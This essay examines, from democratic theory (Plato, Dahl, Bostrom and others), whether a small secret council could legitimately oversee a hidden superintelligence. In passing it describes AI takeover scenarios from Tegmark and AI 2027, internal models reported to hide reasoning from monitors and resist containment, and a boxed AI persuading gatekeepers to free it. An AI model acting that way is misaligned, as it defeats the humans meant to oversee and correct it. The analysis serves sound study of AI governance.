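# The democratic case against a small council of stewards for a hidden superintelligence

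## What guardianship is, and what a stewardship council would be

In democratic theory, guardianship is rule by a minority that claims to surpass everyone else in knowledge and virtue, and that the people it rules cannot remove. Plato gave the idea its classic form, and the American political scientist Robert Dahl gave it its fullest modern criticism. Speculation about artificial intelligence has since revived it. In some scenarios, people build a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human or human institution, and it protects or steers humanity while only a few people know what it is and what it does. A system in that role is a guardian superintelligence, and the few who know make up a stewardship council. No guardian superintelligence exists, but whether such a council could rightly hold its position is mostly an old question, which democratic theorists worked on long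 before anyone applied it to AI.

### Plato's guardians and Dahl's

In the *Republic*, from around 375 BC, Plato has Socrates complain that democracy lets people who care only for their own desires reach power. Socrates' ideal city has three classes. Philosopher-rulers, the guardians, make the decisions, soldiers protect the city, and the producers make goods and do the remaining work. The guardians are entitled to rule because of the knowledge they gain through long philosophical study. The producers do not choose the guardians and cannot dismiss them.

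Dahl returned to the guardians in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). In an essay adapted from that book, he asked whether public affairs had become too complex for democratic government, and described the alternative that people keep proposing, an elite with three qualifications. Its members would have moral understanding, which means knowing which ends are right and how to weigh them against each other. They would have instrumental knowledge of how the world works and which means achieve a given end. And they would have virtue, in the old sense of a settled will to pursue the common good over their own.

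A person can have one of these three qualifications without the others. Suppose a government is deciding whether to close schools in an epidemic. An epidemiologist can estimate how many deaths the closure would prevent, which is instrumental knowledge. Weighing those deaths against a lost year of schooling requires moral judgment, and a career in epidemiology gives no special skill at that. An official who has both answers right may still choose whatever helps win the next election. A guardian must have all three qualifications, to a degree that justifies excluding everyone else.

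Dahl's *Democracy and its critics* (1989) treats guardianship, like anarchism, as an adversary of democracy, and devotes one chapter to it and the next to its critique. *Robert Dahl*, Democracy Paradox's short review of the book, calls guardianship far-fetched and notes that no state has ever practiced it, but sees a resemblance in technocracy and in the central planning of the communist states.

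### Who knows, who commands, who removes

A stewardship council involves three parties: the system, the stewards who make up the council, and a public that does not know the system exists. The kind of council depends on who knows what, who can command whom, and who can remove whom.

The secrecy could be total, with only the stewards knowing that the guardian superintelligence exists. It could also be partial, so that everyone knows a very capable AI exists, and perhaps that a committee looks after it, but only the stewards know what it does. Partial secrecy is easier to imagine in practice, since a superintelligence would presumably need data centres, electricity and staff, which are hard to hide. Even then, the public would have no way to judge the AI that governs them.

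Whether the public can remove stewards depends mostly on what it knows about them. Voters cannot vote out, sue or impeach people whose office they have never heard of, and if they have heard of it, they still lack the facts to judge whether to try. Removal from inside the arrangement is less clear. Stewards may be able to expel one another, and a system that chooses whom to inform may be able to drop a steward by no longer telling that person anything.

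A stewardship council can be one of two kinds. A directing council gives the system its orders. An informed council is told what the system does and may be consulted by it, but cannot give it orders.

Who needs Dahl's three qualifications depends on the kind of council. With a directing council, the system supplies the instrumental knowledge, far more than any human adviser could, but the stewards still choose the ends, so they need the moral understanding and the virtue. They could ask the system for moral advice, but they would then have to decide whether to take it. With an informed council, the system chooses the ends as well, so it needs all three qualifications. Strictly speaking, the system is then the guardian in Dahl's sense, and the stewards are closer to witnesses.

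Several objections therefore apply to only one kind of council. A member of a directing council who wants to ruin a rival can try to have the system do it, but a member of an informed council has no power to give that order. If the system's judgement is bad, a directing council can in principle correct it, while an informed council can only watch or plead with the system. The objection that nobody asked the public applies to both.

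The line between an informed council and a directing one is not always clear. A council whose only power is an off switch counts as a directing council for most purposes, even though it looks like an informed one, because the threat of using the switch could influence everything the system does. A council that only advises is also in command if the system always follows its advice. A steward with no formal power can still go to a newspaper, unless the system prevents it.

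### Four arrangements that resemble it

People who find a stewardship council tolerable are often thinking of a different arrangement that shares a feature or two with it. The table compares both kinds of council with four such arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who knows what the governing body does | Who commands it | Can the public remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing council | The stewards | The stewards | No |
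| Informed council | The stewards | No human | No |
| Independent agency, such as a central bank | The public, apart from some confidential business | The legislature sets the mandate | Yes, through the legislature |
| Open epistocracy | Everyone | Those who count as knowledgeable | Only those who qualify have a full say |
| Superintelligence that rules openly | Everyone, at least in outline | No human | Probably not |
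| Superintelligence hidden from every human | Nobody | No human | No |

A defender of the council would probably compare it first to a central bank. Central bankers are unelected experts who keep some of their deliberations confidential. But legislatures create central banks by public statute and can amend or repeal that statute. A central bank's existence, mandate and interest rate decisions are also public, so voters who dislike the results can at least find out who is responsible.

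Epistocracy distributes political power by knowledge or competence. In the nineteenth century, for instance, John Stuart Mill proposed giving extra votes to people with more education. Like guardianship, epistocracy ranks people by fitness to rule. But when it is practiced openly, the people ranked lower know that they have less power and who has more, and they can argue against the ranking in public.

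The two remaining related scenarios have no stewards. Both are among the twelve possible futures that *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises from the physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0*. In "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. In "protector god", a nearly all-knowing and all-powerful AI maximises human happiness, but intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of controlling their own destiny. It hides well enough that many people doubt it exists.

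A protector god has no stewards, so nobody has to select them, replace them when they die or guard them against bribery. It also has no human witness who could raise the alarm. If the same AI secretly revealed itself to a dozen people, they would be an informed council.

### Tegmark's secret team and the committee in *AI 2027*

Tegmark's book also contains something close to a directing council under total secrecy. It opens with a story about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company that builds a superhuman AI called Prometheus and keeps it confined. The group uses Prometheus to make money, then to build a media empire behind front companies, and eventually to take over the world, without the public knowing that a single system is behind it all. In the book's "enslaved god" scenario, humans likewise confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth.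 According to Conn's summary, whether these do good or harm depends on the human controllers. The summary doesn't specify how many controllers there are or whether anyone else knows about them, but if they were few and unknown, they would be a directing council.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed version. It is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese rival. In October 2027, a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's best model may be working against its makers. The government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, and tells the public that OpenBrain is now under proper oversight. The story then splits on a committee vote. If the committee votes 6–4 to continue, the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. If it votes 6–4 to slow down, researchers manage to build a superintelligence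 that obeys the committee.

In this slowdown ending, the committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the written document of goals and rules that governs the AI's behaviour, and its formal orders outrank those of any individual project leader. Its members can also read the logs of every exchange between the model and the people on the project, so that no member can secretly use the superintelligence to plot against the others. By the definitions above, this is a directing council, though a somewhat unusual one because it puts real effort into policing itself.

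Its secrecy is partial. The President announces that superhuman AI exists, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version with secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI. When voters at town halls ask who controls the AIs, the Vice President, who is running for President, alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats without giving details. His opponent wants Congress in charge. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, which mostly satisfies people. The deepest secret is a treaty in which the American and Chinese superintelligences agree on how to divide the resources of space. They also draft a decoy treaty, which the public celebrates. The American system reports the whole negotiation to the White House.

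Kokotajlo and colleagues also show the committee struggling to meet Dahl's first qualification. Its members ask whether the Spec could balance everyone's interests equally, whether "everyone" means all humans or only Americans, and what balancing interests would mean. They mostly put these questions off because other matters seem more pressing. The AI has given them more instrumental knowledge than any government has ever had, but they have made little progress on choosing ends.

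The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, calls this stretch a "committee takeover" in its own summary and adds that the committee, thankfully, uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. But in the scenario's appendices, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that the arrangement cannot last, because people would eventually work out how much power the committee has and demand it back. The committee would then have to give up its power or use the AI to subvert democracy, and they find both outcomes plausible. They describe the whole ending as a best guess at how humanity might muddle through, helped by luck and "virtuous people winning power struggles", so the scenario leaves Dahl's third qualification to good fortune.

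They do not recommend it, as they state explicitly in two appendices. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in 2025 that the slowdown ending was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. The group's later scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, recommends almost the opposite. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo explained the plan's reasoning about power in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026. If AIs end up running the economy and the military, he argued, whoever controls the AIs controls everything, so the main thing to avoid is a single dominant army of AIs under a tiny group. Spreading the technology over several companies and countries helps, but a dozen chief executives and three presidents could still form an oligarchy, so the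 plan also has developers publish their research. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

The most detailed account of a stewardship council comes from people who argue against having one. There are proposals to centralise AI development, but a centralised project does not have to be hidden. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) discusses a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most intellectual work). It calls for internal audits on top of ordinary government oversight, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and a response plan for power grabs from inside the project. Such a project could turn into a directing council if its leaders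 hid what the system did and escaped oversight, and the audits and response plan are meant to make that harder.

### Unreleased models in late 2026

Some people already know far more than others about the strongest real AI systems. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. According to these sources, both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released, and many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some question whether to train new ones at all. Another idea is to keep the best models inside the companies and give outsiders some access through products for business, science or mathematics.

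The public does see some of the results. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had stood for more than 150 years, using a research version of the company's model Claude that outsiders cannot use. The AI Futures Project had warned of this sort of gap in its summary of *AI 2027*. It worried that once AI speeds up AI research, a lag of a few months between internal and public models becomes a very large difference in capability, and a small group of company leaders and officials then makes the pivotal decisions with little oversight.

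This is still a long way from a hidden guardian. Mills reports that the internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. They do not protect or steer humanity. The public knows they exist, and they are held by two rival companies rather than one council. Both companies answer to courts and legislatures. The secrecy is also poor, since many insiders were willing to talk to a reporter.

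The insiders also want to keep the models internal for a different reason: they fear that nobody can reliably control them. Mills's sources describe models that are difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. A stewardship council presupposes a system that somebody has good reason to trust, and restricting who may use a model doesn't provide that reason. Anthropic's spokesperson made much the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

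## The case for letting only a few people know

Suppose that somebody did have good reason to trust such a system. A defender of the council could then argue as follows:

1. Some decisions about a guardian superintelligence require knowledge that very few people have.
2. Mistakes in these decisions may be irreversible.
3. If everyone knew about the system, somebody might steal it, attack it or race to build a rival, and the news could cause panic.
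4. If no human knows about the system, no human can check it.
5. A few well-chosen people can provide that check.
6. So it is better for a small group to know than for everybody or nobody to know.

The first three premises are reasons not to tell everyone. Premises 4 and 5 are reasons to tell someone.

### Rare knowledge

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the first atomic bomb, worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction that would burn up the atmosphere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the laboratory's head, Robert Oppenheimer, told his superior and ordered calculations, which indicated that this would not happen. The first nuclear test, in 1945, proved them right. The public knew nothing about this, and a vote on the physics would have been useless. Premise 1 is about decisions of this kind.

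Plato thought that governing was a skill of the same kind. In the *Republic*, he describes a ship whose captain is taller and stronger than the crew, but a little deaf, short-sighted and not much of a navigator. The sailors quarrel over the helm, each sure of his right to steer, though none has learned how. A true pilot has to study the seasons, the stars and the winds, and the sailors would call him a star-gazer and a good-for-nothing. Readers usually take the captain to be the people of Athens and the sailors to be its politicians. Plato adds that the pilot should not have to beg the sailors to let him command.

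The *Statesman*, a later dialogue, compares rulers to physicians. A physician heals according to the art of medicine, whether or not the patient is willing. Plato's main speaker argues that, likewise, the only true government is one whose rulers really possess the science of ruling, whether or not they rule by law and whether or not their subjects are willing. Plato holds that if a skilled physician breaks the written rules and forces a patient to do something beneficial, the patient has no grounds for calling the physician unskilled. The essay *Plato against Democracy* defends the core of this position today, arguing that a regime is defective if it gives a right to take part in political office to people who have shown no qualification for it.

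These analogies are about expertise and do little to justify secrecy. Everyone on the ship can see who is steering, and even an unwilling patient knows there is a physician.

Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, uses the surgeon and the ship's captain too, but his main comparison is with juries. Suppose a jury convicts someone after ignoring the evidence, or because of a conspiracy theory or the defendant's Muslim faith. Brennan argues that it would be unjust to enforce the verdict, even if it happened to be correct and even if the jury had decided all its other cases well. He generalises this into a competence principle, under which it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their life prospects significantly, if the decision is made incompetently or unreasonably, or by people who are incompetent or morally unreasonable. Elections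 have such consequences, so he concludes that people who know too little should not have the vote. An exam, like a driving test, would be one way to exclude them.

Brennan's principle gives a defender of the council only limited support. Under it, some people lose power, but nobody gains a claim to it. Brennan says explicitly that he is arguing against incompetent bosses, not for expert ones, so he avoids the philosopher David Estlund's reply that knowing better doesn't make anyone the boss. A voter exam would also leave a very large number of people voting in public elections. And the principle would apply to each decision the stewards made. A court can overturn a conviction when the jury's misconduct comes to light, but people who have never heard of a council cannot ask anyone to review what it did.

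The political theorist Daniel A. Bell comes closer to making a positive case for the stewards. In *The China Model* (2015), he defends political meritocracy, a system that selects and promotes leaders for superior ability and virtue. He would keep elections for local government, where voters know the issues and mistakes do less harm. He argues that national decisions are more complex and affect many people who have no vote, including future generations and foreigners, so top leaders should rise through examinations and long records of performance. How far China promotes officials this way is disputed. But if the size and complexity of a decision are reasons to take it away from voters, they clearly apply to decisions about a superintelligence.

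Bell concedes that leaders whom voters cannot remove may become corrupt, that the hierarchy may ossify as the people at the top come from an ever narrower circle, and that people outside it may not accept it as legitimate. He suggests remedies such as independent supervision and better pay to limit corruption, and recruitment from more varied backgrounds to keep the hierarchy open. To be accepted as legitimate, he thinks, a meritocracy may need some form of popular consent, possibly a referendum. A secret council could pay its stewards well and choose them from different backgrounds, but it could not hold a referendum on itself without revealing that it exists.

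### What voters don't know, and what crowds do

Defenders of epistocracy have plenty of evidence that voters are badly informed. In a 2014 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 36 percent of American adults could name all three branches of their government, and 35 percent could not name any. Brennan argues that voters stay uninformed because a single vote almost never changes an election, so they can expect to gain too little from learning about politics to justify the effort.

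Quiz scores are not the best evidence. Brennan himself gives the example of Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but follows the advice of her clever and reasonable sister. Sally would fail the exam but might still vote well. It matters more whether ignorance changes what people want from government. The economist Bryan Caplan tested this in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), using a survey of about 1,500 Americans and 250 economists. He estimated what ordinary people would believe if they had an economist's training but the same income, sex, race and so on. Their views shifted a good deal, mostly in the same direction, for example towards less hostility to foreign trade. Critics dispute the method, as the Russian philosopher Nikolai Shaveko (2024) notes in *Демократия и содержательная справедливость* ("Democracy and Substantive Justice"), which defends rule by competent elites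 against Dahl.

The direction matters because an old argument for the crowd depends on it. Aristotle suggested in the *Politics* that many ordinary people may together judge better than a few excellent ones, as a feast to which many contribute can be better than one that a single person pays for. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed mathematically that if people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with the same probability *p* of being right, and *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. If *p* is 0.55, a majority of 101 people is right about 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 people more than 99.9 percent of the time. A majority of eleven stewards who are each right 80 percent of the time is right about 98.8 percent of the time, so the thousand mediocre judges do better. But if *p* is 0.45, the majority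 of the thousand is almost always wrong. Errors that people share, like the ones Caplan reports, also break the assumption of independence.

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, relies less on this arithmetic. In *Democratic Reason* (2012), she argues that groups solve problems well when their members think in different ways. Nobody knows in advance which experience or way of thinking a future problem will require, so the safest policy is to include everybody. Some experimental evidence supports the value of discussion. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber describe a logic puzzle that about 15 percent of people solve alone and up to 80 percent solve after discussing it in a group. A dozen stewards could also have that kind of discussion, since those groups were small, but they would lack the range of experience in a whole population.

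So premise 1 seems true of some decisions and doubtful for others. Most people would be guessing about whether a bomb will ignite the atmosphere, but the people the council leaves out have most of the relevant knowledge about what kind of future people would like to live in.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating states. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall in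 world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

One of his examples is a weapon that gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first. States might attack out of fear, even though all would be better off if nobody did. He lists artificial intelligence among the possible sources of such a weapon. If a guardian superintelligence could prevent a disaster of this kind, revealing it too early, or letting a rival copy it, could be an irreversible mistake.

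Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing a rise in the damage small groups can do with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely extreme cases leads to bad policy.

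Irreversibility is a reason for care, but it doesn't automatically favour a few experts. In 1954 American scientists secretly tested a new hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom calls it lucky that this was the calculation the scientists got wrong, and not the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Handing over power can be irreversible as well. He warns that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

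### What disclosure could set off

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues ways true information can do harm, and premise 3 takes its vocabulary from there. Theft involves what Bostrom calls a data hazard, where a file or blueprint is enough for somebody else to build the thing. A race could start from much less, because merely knowing that something is possible sometimes encourages others to try, as with the atomic bomb. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. An enemy who knows where a system is and what it does is also better placed to attack it.

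He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, to show how hard it is to warn people safely. The physicist who discovers this wants his colleagues to stop publishing. Few will listen unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the secret. Telling a handful of trusted people looks like the sensible compromise, and it is what a defender of the council has in mind.

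In that story the compromise fails. Staff leak the secret, spies carry it abroad, and other scientists work it out for themselves. Bostrom concludes that censorship is "at best a stopgap". Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a memoir that Bostrom calls rather dull, the book became a bestseller. Premise 3 therefore supports a temporary council better than a permanent one.

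The case for secrecy also depends on which facts are dangerous to reveal. Governments keep nuclear weapon designs secret, yet the public knows that the weapons exist and, in most cases, who can order their use. Fear of theft is a reason to hide a superintelligence's weights and security arrangements, but hardly a reason to hide who controls the system or what it has been told to do. Fear of a race is a better reason to hide the system's existence, but it is weaker once rival developers believe that superintelligence is possible.

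### Protected without knowing it

The news could cause panic among the public. It could also do a subtler harm by making people feel that their lives are no longer their own. The protector god in Conn's summary acts to avoid this. A researcher who spends ten years on a vaccine and then learns that a hidden system would have stopped the disease anyway may feel that her work was a kind of game, even though the vaccine works just as well. Others might take less care because they expect the system to rescue them. If nobody knows, people keep trying and take pride in what they achieve.

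In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom calls this a belief-constituted value hazard. If a good life consists partly in believing certain things, or in not knowing others, then information can make that life worse even if it causes no distress. He also describes the opposite view, that someone can be very happy in ignorance and still lack something important. A dying mother may be calmer if nobody tells her that her son has been killed in a war, but on some theories of well-being, not knowing makes her life worse.

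The argument is also about the feeling of control, which a person can have without being in control. It leaves open whether rulers may deceive people for their own good, as with the "noble lie" in the *Republic*. Taken alone, it would justify hiding the system from the stewards as well, since they too would lose the feeling of control if they knew about it.

### Why anyone should know

Premise 4 is close to true by definition, since nobody can check a system they have never heard of. It matters in practice if a superintelligence might misread what people want or have a fault it cannot detect. Stewards could then order it to stop, or at least object if they had no power to command it.

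On premise 5, a defender could say that small private groups talk more frankly. Bostrom cites a study by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) of the committee that sets American interest rates. After the Federal Reserve began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings, members voiced less dissent, and the quality of debate seemed to fall. Shaveko adds, in favour of elites, that a people's inability to pick its experts need not be a problem, since physicists, not voters, certify other physicists, and that different parts of an elite can watch each other through a separation of powers. But Shaveko also wants professional bodies to justify their decisions publicly and to stay as open as possible so that they don't become privileged castes. The Federal Reserve, too, announces its decisions. A hidden council would have the privacy without this openness.

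*Information Hazards* also contains reasons to doubt premise 5. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence confined to exchanging text with human gatekeepers might persuade them to release it. It would have fewer people to persuade if there were fewer stewards. Bostrom also writes that "secrecy breeds corruption," and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that for many insiders, access to classified information is the main source of their power. Such people have a motive to keep things secret for longer than safety requires.

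Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion compares telling a small group only with telling everybody and telling nobody. Another option is that the public could know that the system exists, who controls it and what its goals are, while an elected committee sees the dangerous details. A defender of a stewardship council would have to show that it is better than this arrangement too.

### Where critics disagree

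Critics of the council reject different parts of the argument, and some accept all five premises but still deny the conclusion.

| Objection | What it disputes |
|---|---|
| Choosing ends is not a specialist skill, or large and varied groups do it better | Premise 1: the decisions require rare knowledge |
| The feared disasters are speculative, or people could correct mistakes in time | Premise 2: mistakes may be irreversible |
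| Secrets leak, or the public could know about the system without being able to copy it | Premise 3: wide disclosure is too dangerous |
| A human check on a far more capable system is worth little | The importance of premise 4: without informed humans there is no human check |
| Nobody can reliably select, test and replace the stewards, or keep others from capturing the council | Premise 5: a few well-chosen people can provide the check |
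| Being useful gives nobody a right to rule, and people cannot consent to what they do not know about | The step from the premises to the conclusion |

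## Dahl's critique of guardianship

Dahl tested guardianship on the control of nuclear weapons, the policy that seemed to favour it most. Few policies are as complex, and no other could kill as many people if it went wrong, so a wise minority's claim to rule should be strongest here.

### From atomic energy to a general argument

Dahl first wrote about the problem in November 1953, amid reports that the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb. In an essay excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), he stated as fact that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy". He wrote that secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that mattered to more people than those of any old-fashioned authoritarian. But he didn't think openness alone would solve the problem, because the choices seemed to "defy wide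 popular understanding and control". He suspected that atomic energy belonged to a growing class of problems to which traditional theories of democracy had no rational answer, though he allowed that a healthy democracy might only be adjusting to something new.

Dahl's own early theory left open the possibility that guardianship would be a good idea if suitable guardians could be found. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), he described Western democracies as "polyarchies", in which leaders compete for votes and organised minorities bargain with each other while most citizens take little part. Krouse (1982), in *Polyarchy & Participation*, notes that Dahl compared polyarchy to Aristotle's second-best constitution. Aristotle thought that rule by one or a few people of surpassing wisdom would be better, but that such people are not normally available. According to Krouse, Dahl never said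 whether he agreed that such rule would be the ideal.

*Controlling Nuclear Weapons* closed this gap. Dahl (1985) condensed the book's argument in *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture he gave in Chile during military rule. He set out to show both that guardians would fail and that people would have reason to prefer democracy even if the guardians succeeded. Four years later, in *Democracy and Its Critics*, Dahl placed his critique of guardianship just before his own case for democracy, which begins from equal intrinsic worth and personal autonomy. Dahl (1998) restated the critique briefly for general readers in *On Democracy*.

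### Five moral questions about the bomb

In 1983 the Catholic bishops of the United States published a pastoral letter on nuclear war. Dahl draws five questions from the letter and the debate that followed:

1. Is nuclear war ever morally justifiable?
2. Is it permissible to threaten one in order to prevent it?
3. When, if ever, should a country use nuclear weapons?
4. What may it aim them at?
5. When would surrender be better than starting or continuing a war?

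Facts matter to all five. Anyone considering using a nuclear weapon first needs to estimate how likely a limited exchange is to stay limited. Anyone who wants to spare civilians should know about the German defence ministry's 1962 war games, which resulted in 10 to 15 million simulated deaths although the players had chosen only military targets. But such facts don't settle how many civilian deaths a war aim can justify. The bishops condemned retaliation against enemy cities even after an attack on one's own, and greater knowledge of missiles isn't what leads a strategist to reject that view.

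Dahl sees no reason to think that the small circle of people who made American nuclear policy had any special moral ability, and he suspects that their training may have dulled whatever ability they had. He relies on Paul Bracken, a scholar of nuclear command systems, who reported that strategists and their critics alike tended to think it insane to ask how anyone would actually use the weapons, and that much of what passed for strategic debate only looked logical. Bracken knew of no analysis of how to end a nuclear war in Europe.

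A defender of guardianship can reply that these officials were never true guardians, and that a country should find or train people who combine technical knowledge with moral understanding. The reply is fair so far, because Dahl has shown only that one group of experts had no visible moral expertise, not that nobody could have it. His answer depends on his next arguments, which concern knowledge and virtue.

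### How experts go wrong

Dahl finds weaknesses in technical experts as rulers. Becoming an expert today means learning a great deal about one thing and remaining ignorant of many others. There is also no single science that unites moral understanding with instrumental knowledge, as Plato hoped there would be. Dahl suggests a test for anyone who thinks their discipline is that science. They should explain what policies they would adopt in a dozen different fields, let specialists in each field question them, and let the rest of us judge how they did.

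The remaining weakness, which is harder to see from inside a profession, is that technical judgements often rest on assumptions about how the world generally behaves that experts may never have tested. Ordinary people tend to believe Murphy's law, that whatever can go wrong probably will. It isn't a scientific law, but Dahl thinks experience supports it about as well as it supports many generalisations in social science. He gives three examples of nuclear experts who should have remembered it.

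The United States put several warheads on each of its missiles, with each warhead able to hit a separate target. The Soviet Union did the same, which made arms control harder. By the mid-1980s the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides return to smaller missiles with one warhead each. Critics had predicted the Soviet response, mostly by common sense.

As late as 1982, the warning centre of the North American air defence command had no reliable backup power supply, and everybody had overlooked this.

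The third example is the "football", the locked briefcase with the coded messages a president needs to order a nuclear strike. The official responsible for it from the Johnson administration to the Carter administration later wrote that no president in his time had received more than one memo about its contents, and that one arrived before the inauguration, among dozens of others. The contents changed constantly, but nobody updated the presidents. None of them could open the case, so if the officer carrying it had suffered a heart attack on the way to the president, somebody would have had to blow it open.

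The missile decision was a misjudgement of how a rival would react, and outsiders judged it better. The other two examples were lapses in administration that a more careful expert would have caught, so they are evidence against careless experts more than against expert rule. Dahl also cites broader evidence, a 1980 review by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who looked at studies from many fields and found none that showed an important advantage for experts in forecasting. Dahl concludes that technocrats should be governed rather than govern. He also notes that the mistakes of nuclear planners tend to stay hidden from the public, possibly until it is too late. All of a secret council's mistakes would tend to stay hidden in the same way.

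### Six hundred lives

Dahl uses an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to challenge what Plato's defenders often assume, that guardians could know what is best with near certainty. An unusual flu from Asia is expected to kill 600 people in the United States, and the government can choose between two programmes. The first will save 200 people. The second has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

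On average, the two programmes save the same number:

- First programme: 200 saved for certain.
- Second programme: (1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200 saved on average.

So one can't choose between them by arithmetic. The choice depends on whether one would rather be sure of saving some people or take a chance on saving everyone, and epidemiologists have no special authority on that.

Most people choose the first programme when they hear the problem in these words. Described in terms of deaths, the first programme means that 400 people will die, and the second means a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. The two descriptions are logically identical, but Dahl reports that most people switch to the second programme when they hear the problem this way. Sophisticated respondents do this as often as naive ones.

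The example shows that people, including experts, are inconsistent about risk, a flaw that better reasoning could correct. It also shows that even a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to decide how much risk to accept, and no further fact about the flu would settle that.

Real decisions are harder, because the probabilities are usually unknown and the outcomes involve different kinds of value. Dahl imagines two defence strategies. The first has a substantial chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, it will kill almost every American. The second is much less likely to prevent war, but the war would kill about a quarter of the population. Dahl gives no exact probabilities, but suppose the chance of war is 10 percent under the first strategy and 60 percent under the second. The expected loss is then about 10 percent of the population (0.10 × 1) under the first and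 15 percent (0.60 × 0.25) under the second. The first strategy has the lower expected loss, but only it could end the whole society. Someone who thinks the end of a society is worse than the sum of the deaths could reasonably choose the second.

Dahl slightly overstates his point when he says that in such cases the expert's advantage shrinks until it disappears. If better research showed that the second flu programme had a one-half chance of success, it would save 300 people on average, and anyone choosing should want to know that. Knowledge improves the estimates, sometimes so much that nearly everyone would agree on the choice. But when the choice remains close, knowing more doesn't give the expert a better claim than anyone else to decide which gamble a country should take.

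### Authority that nobody can take back

Dahl next asks whether others could rely on the virtue of people who knew best, if such people existed. The answer depends partly on what kind of authority those people would hold.

The American officials who make nuclear decisions hold delegated authority, which those who granted it can lawfully take back. They can abuse it, which Dahl regards as a serious problem, but they are under political control formally and, to some extent, in practice. They also grew up in a democratic culture and may care what the public thinks. Guardians would hold alienated authority, which the people would have given up permanently and could recover only by revolution. Guardians would also have little reason to respect public opinion, since by their own theory it isn't knowledge.

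In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl adds that people can lose their authority gradually, without any change in the law. In a passage quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, he argues that if most people know too little even to understand the terms on which they could safely delegate a decision, they have lost control of it, and "the external forms of democracy clothe a de facto regime of guardianship". He thought this had already happened with nuclear weapons. Americans had handed a small group "decisions of incalculable importance to ourselves and mankind", and he thought it far from clear how they could regain control they had never had.

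By this standard, a council's authority can be formally delegated but alienated in practice. The committee in *AI 2027* is an example. It includes an elected President, but voters don't know enough to judge what it does. A totally secret council goes beyond anything Dahl describes, because people can't revolt against a council they don't know exists.

An article in Foreign Policy In Focus praises Dahl's book but objects that he treats nuclear weapons as something to which society must adjust. If a technology is too complex for democratic control, a country could also get rid of it. The same option exists for a superintelligence that nobody has built yet.

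### Acton and Mill

Dahl distrusts guardians mainly for the reason the English historian Lord Acton gave in 1887: "Power tends to corrupt; absolute power corrupts absolutely." In *On Democracy*, Dahl predicts that guardians who are wise and worthy when they take power will probably abuse it within a few years or generations. He expects them to favour their relatives and their own group, extract wealth from their subjects, and use the state's monopoly on force to silence critics.

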